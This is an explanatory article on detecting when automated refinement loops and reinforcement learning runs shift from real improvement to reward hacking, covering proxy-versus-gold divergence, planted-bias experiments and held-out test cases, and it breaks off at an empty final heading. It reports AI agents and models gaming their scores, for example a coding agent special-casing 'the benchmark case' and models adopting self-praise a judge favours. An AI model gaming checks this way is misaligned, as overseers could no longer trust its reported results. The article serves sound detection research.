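# Detecting When an Automated Refinement Loop Shifts from Genuine Improvement to Metric Exploitation

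## Refinement loops, proxy scores and what counts as exploitation

A refinement loop is an automated process that proposes a change to a piece of work, scores the result, keeps the change only if the score rises, and repeats, without a person deciding each step. AI developers run such loops on computer programs, on the instructions they give to language models, on written answers and on the models themselves. The score is a proxy for something harder to measure, such as whether a program is good or an answer is true, and like any proxy it has errors. A loop that runs long enough may start keeping changes that raise the score only because of these errors. The score then keeps climbing while the work stays the same or gets worse, and someone who watches only the score cannot tell. Most researchers call this reward hacking. The practical problem is noticing it in time to stop the loop or go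 back to an earlier version, without also stopping loops that are still making progress.

### One turn of the loop

*Autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), a small and widely copied example from March 2026, sets a coding agent (a language model that can edit and run files) to work overnight on improving the training of a smaller language model. It has three main files. The first holds the training data and the scoring code, and nobody changes it during a run. The second, train.py, holds the small model and its training procedure, and the agent may change anything in it. The third is a page of plain-English instructions written by the human.

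A turn begins when the agent edits train.py, for example by halving the batch size, the amount of text the model processes before each weight update. The script then trains the model for exactly five minutes and reports one score, validation bits per byte, where lower is better. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026), which builds on Karpathy's design, defines this score as the sum of −log₂ of the probability the model gave to each successive token (a word or word fragment) of the validation text, divided by the text's length in bytes. Dividing by bytes allows a fair comparison between models with different vocabularies, and the fixed training time does the same for models of different sizes. The five-minute limit also means that the loop runs about twelve trials an hour.

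Git, the standard tool for recording versions of code, does the rest. As an engineer writing for the technology publisher O'Reilly describes it, the agent keeps the edit if the number beats the best so far and reverts it otherwise. Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, writes the same rule as a formula, for a loop that speeds up programs on graphics processors (GPUs). Let c* be the version currently kept, c the new candidate and S the score, with higher better. Then:

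c* becomes c if S(c) > S(c*); otherwise c* stays.

Most turns of the loop end in a revert. Karpathy's run yielded 20 improvements from 700 experiments in 48 hours. The O'Reilly engineer's overnight run kept 9 of 40 edits, discarded 28 and crashed on 3. It still improved the validation loss by 5.9%.

The rule only compares two numbers. During that overnight run, a linter, a program that tidies code automatically, reset a learning rate from 0.5 to 0.3 each time the agent saved the file. The loop wasted about four hours this way, while the scores looked plausible and no error message appeared. Such designs do protect the scoring code. The agent's instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026) put the evaluation function, the time budget and the amount of validation text off limits, because an agent that could edit them could get a better score without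 training a better model. An agent may still have other ways to do this. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) mentions two, changing the random seed and narrowing the validation data.

Karpathy's loop edits code, but little in its logic depends on that. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares loops by what they change and what remains afterwards. Weight training scores a model's outputs and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely, leaving a new version of the model. Selection among samples can leave the model unchanged. In the simplest form, best-of-n, the system draws n outputs and returns the one with the highest score, and only the scorer and the selection procedure carry over to the next request. Prompt optimisation revises the standing instructions, examples or memory that a model reads before each task. It leaves a text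 that people can read, compare and restore, but a misleading line in a shared prompt can affect a whole class of later replies. When a model redrafts a single answer in response to feedback, only that answer remains, so an error may spoil just one reply.

### Proxy and gold

Each of these loops optimises a proxy score, the measurement it can afford to take on every turn. Its owner wants quality in some fuller sense. Wahi gives both a symbol. For a system π that receives tasks x and produces outputs y, let R(x, y) be the reward an output deserves and R̂(x, y) the reward the evaluator gives it. Averaging over tasks and outputs yields

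J(π) = E[R(x, y)] and Ĵ(π) = E[R̂(x, y)],

where Ĵ reads "J-hat". The loop works on Ĵ. Nobody observes J, which is an idealisation, so in practice a gold score takes its place: expert review, tests that somebody else wrote, or a slower and more careful evaluation that the loop does not optimise. Gold scores have errors too, and Wahi asks researchers to state what their independent evaluation actually measures and not to treat it as an oracle.

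A difference between the two scores is not harmful by itself. An evaluator that overrates every output by five points still ranks them correctly, and a loop that follows the ranking will improve the work. The difference can cause harm only when the errors favour some outputs over others and the search can reach the favoured ones.

### When a rising score is exploitation

Exploitation is a rise in the proxy score that comes from the proxy's errors and brings no matching rise in quality. The clearest sign is a step at which the two scores part:

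Ĵ(t+1) > Ĵ(t) while J(t+1) < J(t).

The formal definition from Skalse and colleagues, summarised in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), reserves "reward hacking" for cases in which optimising the proxy strictly lowers the true reward, J. That is too narrow for deciding whether to halt a loop. Wahi describes a production system in which a revised prompt raised the pass rate on one criterion from 23.1% to 80.0%, as scored by a judge (a language model that grades outputs). The new prompt had adopted the judge's preferred vocabulary, and the system's precision in identifying defects did not change. Because J stayed flat, the strict definition excludes this case, even though the higher pass rate reflected no real improvement.

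Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues use the wider test in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*. They count any proxy gain as reward hacking if it comes without a gain on tasks the agent could not see. They found this in 73.8% of optimisations on KernelBench, a set of GPU programming problems, and in 46.8% on ALE-Bench, a set of algorithm problems.

An exploit can also be present from the first step, leaving no turning point to detect. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports a case close to this, in which an agent's GPU program appeared to run more than 1,000 times faster than the original in early runs. The test harness was reusing its inputs, and the researchers responded by forbidding programs that cache results by input identity. In a run that starts this way, a monitor that relies on Ĵ and J diverging has no earlier period of genuine improvement to compare against.

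Exploitation does not require intent. Gallego did not prompt any model to cheat or show any of them the results of the final check. The loop kept whatever scored higher, which was enough to produce exploitation. But it is not inevitable. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), the rate of reward hacking fell over successive generations of agents on tasks outside the benchmark used to select them, though the experiment does not identify which of the many rewrites caused the drop.

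### Five explanations for the same chart

A chart of Ĵ shows a line going up. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split a judge's score into parts that help to explain why:

score = true quality + bias + noise.

They call it hacking when the average bias rises while true quality stays flat or falls. But any of the three terms can raise the total. The choice of cases for computing the score and the choice of cases for checking it add two further complications.

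A rising score often reflects real improvement. In Gallego's experiments, language models rewrote GPU programs while the loop scored their speed on a few settings. Of the 53 programs that gained at least 5%, 37 kept the gain on a setting the loop did not score.

Overfitting to the measured cases is harder to classify. One of Gallego's programs, a simulation of magnetism on a grid, became faster on the smallest grid the loop measured and about 4% slower on both larger ones. The average still rose, so the loop kept the change, but the program ran at 0.94 times its original speed on an unseen grid. The evaluator's timings were correct, and its only fault was in which grids it timed and how it averaged the results.

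Noise can improve the score when the work hasn't changed, because two runs of the same training script rarely give the same number. Zanolini and Le (2026), in *Who Moved the Frontier?*, show that if the candidate and the current best each get one fresh run and any better score is accepted, a change that does nothing will pass half the time under normally distributed noise. On their small language model, scored in bits per byte like Karpathy's, such a check accepted a renamed variable in 8 of 20 trials. This result is a fair counterexample to the proposition in *AutoResearch-RL* that, with a fixed time budget and identical hardware, the ranking of two configurations reflects a genuine difference in capability.

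This can happen without deliberate resubmission, because every worthless edit the agent proposes is another chance for one to be accepted by luck. If each has an even chance, five such edits have a 97% chance of getting at least one accepted. The recorded gains are also inflated, because gains that bad luck pushes below the bar are not recorded. Zanolini and Le calculate that when single runs vary with a standard deviation of 37.9 thousandths of a bit per byte, a useless change that is accepted shows an average gain of 42.8 thousandths. Reruns expose luck with fairly little compute. *AutoScientists* (2026) accepts an improvement outright only if it exceeds two standard deviations of the run-to-run noise, and reruns smaller ones with a new seed.

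Rerunning an evaluation does not correct an evaluator's error. The harness that reused its inputs and the judge biased towards certain vocabulary would both have given the same wrong verdict again, and this repeatability distinguishes exploitation from luck. Fresh test cases may not help either. Wahi points out that new inputs scored by the same biased judge can reveal memorised cases but still miss a shortcut that works on that judge for every input.

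The remaining case that can be mistaken for exploitation arises from the check rather than the loop's own score. Another of Gallego's programs, a wave simulation, gained 26% on the measured grids and nothing on the hidden one. The gain was real, but on the hidden grid the original program already ran at 97% of what the hardware could deliver, which left almost no room for improvement.

The line between overfitting and exploitation is partly a matter of convention, because a thin set of test cases is also a flaw in the proxy. Gallego separates the two. Of the 16 programs whose gains failed to carry over, the audit graded 11 as gamed, 3 as overfit and 2 as benign because the check left no room for improvement. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues do not break down their headline percentages this way, so some of their 73.8% may reflect overfitting, luck or a check that left no room for improvement.

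### Onset, and how a detector can be wrong

Onset is the step, or interval of steps, at which exploitation becomes established. In a keep-or-revert loop, it can be a single identifiable turn, when an exploiting candidate replaced the previous version. In weight training, exploitation spreads gradually, so researchers have to choose a threshold. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) uses the first training step at which at least half of the sampled outputs hack. It also found that repeated runs of the same training recipe reach that point at different steps, so the onset step in one run only roughly predicts the onset step in the next.

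Wang, Hao and colleagues planted known biases in a judge to observe when exploitation begins. They count it as having begun when the gap between the biased and clean scores and the share of high-scoring outputs that use the shortcut both reach set thresholds. They apply 12 pairs of thresholds and report the most frequent onset step, along with the earliest and the latest. On one dataset, with a judge that favoured self-praise, the most frequent onset was step 478, and the range was 478 to 492. With a judge that favoured a certain format, the most frequent onset was step 301, but the latest was step 443.

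A detector is any rule that examines a running loop and either raises an alarm or lets the loop continue. A false stop halts or reverts a loop that was still making real progress, while a missed stop lets a loop continue after exploitation has begun. Sensitivity is the share of loops with exploitation that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of loops without exploitation that it leaves alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team runs 200 loops under a detector and then carefully reviews them to establish which were exploiting their scores.

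| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploiting loops | 32 | 8 | 40 |
| Loops making real progress | 16 | 144 | 160 |

Sensitivity is 32 out of 40, or 80%, and specificity is 144 out of 160, or 90%, but a third of the alarms (16 of 48) flagged loops that weren't exploiting the metric. If only 10 of the 200 loops had been exploiting it, the same detector would have raised about 8 correct alarms and 19 false ones. How much to trust an alarm therefore depends on how common exploitation is in the loops being monitored, and which type of error matters more depends on the harm each one causes.

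Neither rate measures delay, the number of steps from onset to alarm. An alarm 300 steps after onset still counts as a hit in the table, although the work has not improved or has got worse over those steps. Delay should be reported separately, but it is only as precise as the estimate of the onset. In the run with the judge that favored formatting, an alarm at step 350 would come 49 steps late by the most frequent answer for the onset, but 93 steps early by the latest of the 12 answers, which would make it a false stop.

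## The gap between the proxy score and the gold score

The most direct way to find the onset of exploitation is to measure the gold score periodically during a run, plot it alongside the proxy score, and look for the point where the two diverge. Most of what researchers know about this signal comes from experiments with artificial gold scores, which are easy enough to compute throughout a run.

### The rise and fall of the gold score

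Developers often train chat models against a reward model, a language model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer a person would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far one can optimise against such a model before the answers get worse. Human grading on that scale would have cost too much, so they used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold score, in place of human judgement. They had this model label 100,000 pairs of answers and used most of the labels to train proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which updates the chat model's weights.

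The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on climbing. To put different runs on one scale, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimised system's distribution of outputs has moved from the original model's. It is the average, over the optimised system's outputs, of the logarithm of how much likelier each output has become. For best-of-n it depends only on n:

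KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

With natural logarithms this gives 1.4 at n = 10 and 5.9 at n = 1,000. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence, and measure the gold score R from its starting level. The curves that fitted best were

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α reflects how fast quality improves early on, and β reflects how fast the proxy's errors reduce that gain. Both depend on the proxy and the optimisation method.

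Setting the slope to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β), where the gain is α²/(4β). (A chart caption in the paper mislabels this distance as the maximum score.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so the peak lies at d = exp(α/β − 1).

The best-of-n curve is flat near its top and returns to its starting level only at d = α/β, twice the distance of the peak and four times the KL divergence. If the peak fell at n = 20, tripling n to 60 would lose only about 5% of the gain, and the whole gain would be lost only at an n of about 10,000. Stopping slightly late therefore does little harm in this setting, but the flat top also makes the peak hard to locate with a noisy gold score.

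Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it cannot hold at the very start of training. Larger proxies had a smaller β. The size of the model being optimised mattered much less. The gold scores of versions with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

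Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so knowing where the gold score peaks for one method is little help in predicting where it peaks for another. Adding a KL penalty did not change the gold score at a given KL divergence, so the penalty worked like stopping early.

### What the 2026 work changes

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons in the proxy's training data and K is the KL divergence a team allows, the achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

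√min(log M, K).

In their mathematical model, the quality of possible responses is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. No method of choosing responses can gain more than σ√(2K), where K is the KL divergence, however good its data. The gain also can't exceed σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)), where M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm in the second limit, more optimisation can add almost no real quality. The KL budget should therefore grow with log M. Ten times as many comparisons justify about 2.3 more units of KL divergence, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many draws.

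Aouad and colleagues tested this using gold scores from a reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, each trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, against 57.1% for M itself. Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the sharply diminishing return on data is more certain than the exact formula. The fits cover only the height of the peak, not its position, and the researchers have not yet tested the law on human preferences or on models trained against the proxy. The results are good evidence against using one KL limit for every proxy, but they do not give a stopping point for a particular run.

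Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, try to forecast the curve before optimisation starts. In Gao's notation, their forecast is Ad + Bd², the same form as the best-of-n law. They estimate both coefficients from items each rated by several people. A is √2 times the covariance of the human and proxy scores, divided by the proxy's standard deviation, so it is positive when the two scores tend to rise together. B corrects for how quality changes as selection concentrates on high-scoring items.

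On summaries, translations and stories, this forecast beat one that used A alone. But Choi and colleagues checked it only up to a KL divergence of 0.10, and even best-of-2 reaches 0.19 by the formula above. When they trained a model against a proxy, the gain was about half the forecast. They warn that a negative B means the gain is starting to level off, and does not predict a later fall. The method can help a team decide whether a proxy is worth optimising, but not when to stop.

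### A worked example with five outputs

Wahi shows the rise and fall in an example small enough to work by hand. In it, a model can produce only five outputs, and "proxy A" scores the two rarest far too high.

| Output | Chance per draw | True score | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 |

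Best-of-n returns output c when all n draws are c or worse by the proxy's ranking and at least one of them is c. The chance that a single draw is c or worse is 0.96, and the chance that it is b or worse is 0.80. For n = 8, the chance of returning c is therefore

0.96⁸ − 0.80⁸ = 0.721 − 0.168 = 0.554.

The same subtraction gives 0.004 for a, 0.164 for b, 0.239 for d and 0.039 for e. Weighting the scores by these chances gives

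proxy: 0.164 × 0.45 + 0.554 × 0.80 + 0.239 × 0.92 + 0.039 × 1.00 = 0.776

true: 0.164 × 0.50 + 0.554 × 0.90 + 0.239 × 0.40 + 0.039 × 0.10 = 0.680.

Repeating the calculation for other values of n gives the whole curve.

| n | Proxy score | True score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.309 | −0.008 |
| 4 | 0.648 | 0.624 | 0.025 |
| 8 | 0.776 | 0.680 | 0.096 |
| 100 | 0.950 | 0.290 | 0.659 |

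A sample of eight draws usually contains c and seldom contains anything with an inflated proxy score. A sample of a hundred draws contains e 39% of the time, and whenever it does, e is selected. The true score peaks at n = 8 and, from n = 87 on, is lower than the score of a single unselected draw.

Between n = 4 and n = 8 the gap nearly quadruples, but the gold score is still improving. A rule that halted the loop as soon as the gap widened would stop too early here. The direction of the gold score is the better guide, and Wahi recommends reporting both scores, not just the difference between them.

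### Other shapes of curve

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) describes four ways the true score can change as selection on an imperfect proxy gets stronger: it can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. The paper defines inference-time reward hacking as a fall in the true score beyond some strength of selection, while the proxy score and the KL divergence keep rising. It calls the turning point the hacking threshold.

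The shape of the curve depends on which outputs the proxy misjudges. Wahi's proxy B scores the same five outputs but gives its highest score, 0.90, to output a, which is the most common output and is worthless. With only two draws, the true score drops from 0.309 to 0.179 while the proxy score rises from 0.75 to 0.85. Because the true score falls from the start, with no later peak to detect, a monitor also needs a gold score for the starting version.

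The gold score can also stall without falling. *Countdown-Code* (2026) describes a testbed that withholds the true reward from training and uses it only to watch for divergence. Some models began exploiting the proxy after their true reward had levelled off, while others stopped producing correct solutions and used the exploit instead.

The true score can fall and later recover as optimization continues, so even a lasting fall doesn't prove that further optimization is useless. Suppose an output is worth 1 if its proxy score lies between the 90th and 99th percentiles or above the 99.99th, and 0 otherwise. Under best-of-n, the expected true score is then about 0.09 at n = 1, 0.70 at n = 20, 0.06 at n = 500 and almost 1 at n = 100,000. This contradicts a theorem stated by Khalaf and colleagues, which says that the true score under best-of-n changes direction at most once for any bounded, non-negative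 true reward. The claim does hold when quality, plotted against the proxy score, changes direction at most once. That condition may be common, but anyone who stops permanently at the first fall is assuming it.

Where the assumption holds, Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm HedgeTune can find the threshold without running the full search. It starts with outputs from the unoptimised model that have both a proxy score and a true score, and converts the proxy scores to percentiles u between 0 and 1. Best-of-n returns an output at percentile u with probability density n·uⁿ⁻¹, so the same sample gives the average true score for every n. HedgeTune then solves for the n at which the slope of that average is zero.

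In one test, the proxy scores were wrong for only the top 5% of 60,000 responses, but a softened form of best-of-n, tuned in this way, still produced about 10% more true reward than the plain form from around n = 50. This tuning requires gold scores only once, because best-of-n always draws from the same model. But in a loop that builds each candidate on the last, later candidates may be unlike anything in the calibration sample.

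A constant offset between the proxy and gold scores does not change how candidates rank, so it does not harm the search or move the peak. In *Agentic Explainable Artificial Intelligence (Agentic XAI) Approach To Explore Better Explanation* (2025), a loop refined recommendations for rice growers in Japan. In every series of scores, the average from a panel of language-model judges peaked within one round of the round human experts liked best, although individual judges varied widely.

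A large enough offset will still trigger a false alarm at step one if the alarm goes off whenever the gap exceeds a fixed size. Subtracting the starting gap from each later measurement avoids this.

Random error, by contrast, can widen the gap without ever lowering the gold score. Gao and colleagues work out the case in which the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. If the noise varies as much as quality does, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of real improvement, so the gap widens for as long as the search continues.

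### Dating the onset with a planted bias

The experiments in which Wang, Hao and colleagues planted biases in a judge come from their testbed, CHERRL. They trained a language model with 4 billion parameters by reinforcement learning against a judge that scores answers by written criteria. A second judge looked for one planted feature and awarded a bonus when it found it:

proxy score = clean score + 0.5 × b,

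where b is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if not. The model trained on the total, and the clean score served as the gold score. The planted features were certain words, a polite or blessing tone, praise of the answer itself, and a fixed format. With one dataset of instructions and one of health questions, this made eight settings.

CHERRL defines the onset of exploitation as the first training step at which two signals both reach their thresholds. One is the reward gap, which is the difference between the proxy and clean scores, and the other is the share of high-scoring outputs (those with a proxy score of at least 0.99) that use the shortcut. CHERRL averages each signal over five training steps. The 12 pairs of thresholds combine gaps of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 with shares of 15%, 20%, 25% and 30%. The bonus is the only difference between the two scores, so a gap of 0.10 means that a fifth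 of the outputs receive it.

Exploitation appeared in six of the eight settings. It did not appear with the tone bias on instructions or the format bias on health questions, perhaps because those features are rare there and the model had few chances to be rewarded for them.

| Training data | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Words | 91 | 0.91 |
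| Instructions | Words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Format | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio covers the first 60 steps, before exploitation began in any run. It is the odds that a successful answer contained the feature, divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful answers. Exploitation generally began later when the ratio was lower, although there were only six runs and the three earliest onsets are out of order. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that when training reinforces good work, it also reinforces the features that accompany it. If so, models first find the shortcuts that look most like part of a good answer.

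For the word bias on health questions, onset also came earlier with larger bonuses: at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. Researchers can use these known onsets to score detectors that read only a run's logs.

### When the gold score hides the problem

Wang, Hao and colleagues then tested the exploiting models on outside benchmarks. The target benchmark was IFBench for the models trained on instructions and HealthBench for those trained on health questions. The researchers also used two more general benchmarks, Arena-Hard and WritingBench.

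| Training data | Planted bias | Target benchmark | Arena-Hard | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | 33.3 | 8.5 | 4.4 |
| Instructions | Words | 27.3 | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Instructions | Format | 27.3 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 23.7 | 10.5 | 3.9 |
| Health | None | 47.4 | 10.6 | 4.1 |
| Health | Words | 44.4 | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Health | Tone | 43.2 | 10.7 | 4.0 |
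| Health | Self-praise | 36.1 | 8.5 | 3.3 |

Every exploiting model did worse on its target benchmark than the cleanly trained model. Self-praise caused the largest loss in instruction following, lowering the IFBench score from 33.3 to 23.7. But the self-praising model scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the cleanly trained model, so a team that used Arena-Hard as its gold score would have preferred the exploiting model.

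The choice of gold score can hide metric exploitation. Arena-Hard uses a language model to compare pairs of answers, and Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that this model rewards some of the same patterns as the biased judge. The effect is inconsistent, since self-praise lowered the Arena-Hard score of the model trained on health questions.

Comparing a model only with its starting point can also hide exploitation. Before any training, the model scored 42.8 on HealthBench. The models that exploited the word and tone biases finished at 44.4 and 43.2, so both improved. Only the comparison with clean training, which reached 47.4, shows how much of the possible gain they missed, and an ordinary run has no clean run to compare against.

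### Scarce, slow and noisy

Outside a testbed, the main limit of the method is the gold score, because human judgement is expensive and people often disagree. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, put typical agreement between annotators at 60 to 75%. They repeated Gao's experiment with open models and mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate this disagreement. Even with a reward model in place of people, generating and scoring 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts took about 700 hours of computing on A100 GPUs.

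Disagreement between graders also makes the gap harder to measure. Two of the CHERRL researchers graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1. This does not affect the reward gap in the testbed, because the clean score cancels out in the subtraction. In an ordinary run, with a judge as the proxy and people as the gold score, a gap of 0.10 on a single answer would be about the size of normal disagreement, so only an average over many answers could reveal a bias that small.

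*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a training run for legal reasoning in which a small test set made an early warning sign hard to interpret. On 84 held-out questions, the model's accuracy was 50% at step 15, 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45. The first drop amounts to five questions, too few to justify halting a run. By step 45, the proxy score was clearly rising and the model was answering 14 fewer questions correctly than at step 15, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01. The decline over the whole run was too large to be noise. On a set of 320 questions, accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, with 141 answers going from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

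Infrequent gold-score checks delay detection. In the CHERRL run with the word bias on health questions, the shortcut's prevalence passed 20% at step 93 and 60% at step 111. If a team had taken a gold score every 50 steps, that whole rise could have fallen between two checks. The format bias on instructions spread far more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%, so the same schedule would have caught it during the rise. Automatic stopping rules such as *EvalStop* (2026), a scheduler that ends training jobs based on a downstream benchmark, face the same delay.

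Finally, the gold score can be wrong. Gao and colleagues print the best-of-n answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At n = 10 the answer was "A sponge", which is correct, with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100 it was about a tornado, with a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000 it was about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's.

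## Held-out test cases

Human judgement is usually too slow and expensive to supply a gold score throughout a run. But many loops already have a scorer that their owners trust on any single case, such as a stopwatch or a unit test. The gains may still not extend beyond the scored cases, and a team can test that with little effort by hiding some cases from the loop.

### How the check works

Before the run starts, the team sets some cases aside. The loop scores each candidate on the remaining, visible cases and keeps or reverts it as usual. The held-out cases stay behind an information barrier, so no score, error message or description of them reaches the agent or the keep-or-revert rule. After the run, the team scores both the starting version and the final version on each set. If the score is speed, it compares two ratios:

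visible gain = final speed ÷ starting speed, on the visible cases

held-out gain = final speed ÷ starting speed, on the held-out cases.

If a program shows a gain of 3 on the visible cases and 2.8 on the held-out cases, the improvement carried over, but a held-out gain of only 0.9 means the program got faster only on the visible cases. The starting version has to run on both sets because the held-out cases may be harder.

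Held-out cases from a random split are of the same kind as the rest, so they expose memorised answers but not a shortcut that works on all such cases. Cases that differ in a chosen way, such as a larger grid or a later period, are a tougher test. Failures on them are harder to interpret, though, because they may require something the loop's owner never asked for.

Shin (2026), in *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, had a coding agent search for better ways to combine 23 forecasts of economic growth in the euro area. The loop scored each method on data up to 2016. Shin held out the data for 2017 to 2025 until all three searches, totaling 661 experiments, had ended. The table shows each method's forecast error divided by the error of a simple average of the forecasts, so a value below 1 means the method was more accurate than the average.

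| Search | Visible years | Held-out years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | 0.808 | 1.089 |

Search 3 had a larger visible gain than search 1 and still ended up worse than the simple average. With only 36 quarters in the held-out period, none of the three held-out differences is statistically significant. Shin also points out that the barrier covered only the agent's files, and the language model may have learned about those years in training.

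Google gives similar advice to users of AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs with language models. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* recommends validating winning programs on held-out data after the experiment and keeping the scoring code in a file the model cannot see. It also suggests checking that each program gives the same output when run twice on the same input, and treating a run time of microseconds as a possible sign of a hard-coded answer. The page gives no figures on how often these measures work.

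A single check at the end can reject a result, but it does not show when exploitation began. A team that saves every version the loop keeps can find this out afterwards by scoring the versions in order on the held-out cases. Gallego did this for three runs. In each, the visible and held-out scores moved together until one identifiable candidate replaced the current version. After that, the visible score kept rising, while the held-out score fell below the original program's or the output became wrong. The version just before that candidate is the obvious one to return to.

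### Sixteen gains that did not carry over

Gallego's experiments, the source of several examples above, thoroughly test this check on a keep-or-revert loop. They cover 22 GPU programming tasks, of which twelve come from cryptography and ten are scientific computations from an earlier benchmark, *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026). Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 worked on the tasks separately, mostly for 10 to 15 rounds each. The loop timed each new program on three configurations (settings such as the grid size or the type of arithmetic) and scored it zero if it gave a wrong answer on any of them. A fourth configuration stayed hidden until the end.

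The 65 completed runs produced 53 programs that gained at least 5% on the measured configurations. Of these 53, 16 (30%) fell short of a 5% gain on the held-out configuration: ten ran slower than the original, two gave wrong results, and four ran at almost exactly the original speed. The 30% rate is uncertain because there were so few runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 20% to 44%.

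Gallego then had a language model, Claude Fable 5, audit the sixteen. For each one, the model had to cite the code that explained the shortfall, or the measurements that explained it if the case was benign.

| Audit finding | Programs | What went wrong | Example: visible and held-out gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the measured configuration | 9 | Other configurations ran through correct but neglected code | Fourier transform: 2.95, 0.23 |
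| Wrong on unmeasured inputs | 2 | Code that never ran during the search contained an error | Lookup proof: 36.5, wrong output |
| Fitted to the statistics of the measured cases | 3 | The method suited the measured sizes or data and little else | Sorting points into buckets: 6.87, 1.02 |
| Benign | 2 | The held-out configuration left no room for a gain | Wave simulation: 1.26, 1.00 |

In the lookup proof, a constant was off by 5 in about 9 billion. The loop never ran the code that used it because no measured configuration used that type of arithmetic. The other wrong program, a statistical sampler, had versions for 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent everything else to the 32-dimensional version, including the held-out case, which had 24 dimensions.

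The sumcheck task shows how a program can gain so much in one place and lose in another. Sumcheck is a procedure used in some cryptographic proofs. In one round of it, the program receives d tables of numbers and takes a pair of entries from each. It draws a straight line through each pair and reads off the line's value at t = 0, 1, …, d. At each t it multiplies the d values together, and it adds up these products over all the pairs. Every measured configuration had d = 2. With the pair a₀, a₁ from one table and b₀, b₁ from the other, the lines reach 2a₁ − a₀ and 2b₁ − b₀ at t = 2, so the program needs just three products:

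a₀b₀, a₁b₁ and (2a₁ − a₀)(2b₁ − b₀).

In the fourth round, Opus 4.7 wrote out these three multiplications as a fast path for d = 2, which it called "the benchmark case". Any other d went through a general loop that the search was not rewarded for improving. The held-out configuration used a different number system and had d = 3, which takes two multiplications at each of four values of t. The finished program ran 8.14 times as fast as the original on the measured configurations but 0.90 times as fast on the held-out one.

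The held-out case was fair, because GPT-5.5's program for the same task gained a factor of 10.1 on the measured configurations and 4.28 on the held-out one. The written rules did not prevent special-casing. They forbade fixing configuration values in the code in advance, and Opus 4.7's first program complied by reading d at run time and then comparing it with 2. When Gallego repeated the run, Opus 4.7 produced a program with no test for d = 2. It sped up multiplication only in the measured number system, and its held-out result was almost the same as the first program's. A search of the code for added branches would find only the first program.

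The audit's categories are less certain than the timings. A second language model regraded the sixteen programs and five others without seeing the first grades. It agreed with the first grades on 15 of the 21 programs, and on 18 when the categories were reduced to gamed or benign. Two of the disputed programs had held-out gains of 0.94 and 0.97, which the second grader attributed to noise. Gallego's *Metal-Sci* lends this some support, reporting that held-out speeds, as a share of the hardware's limit, could shift by tens of percentage points between sessions. The final ratios come from a single session to reduce this problem, but a held-out gain of 0.94 is still weak evidence of a failure, unlike a gain of 0.23.

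### When the held-out case leaks

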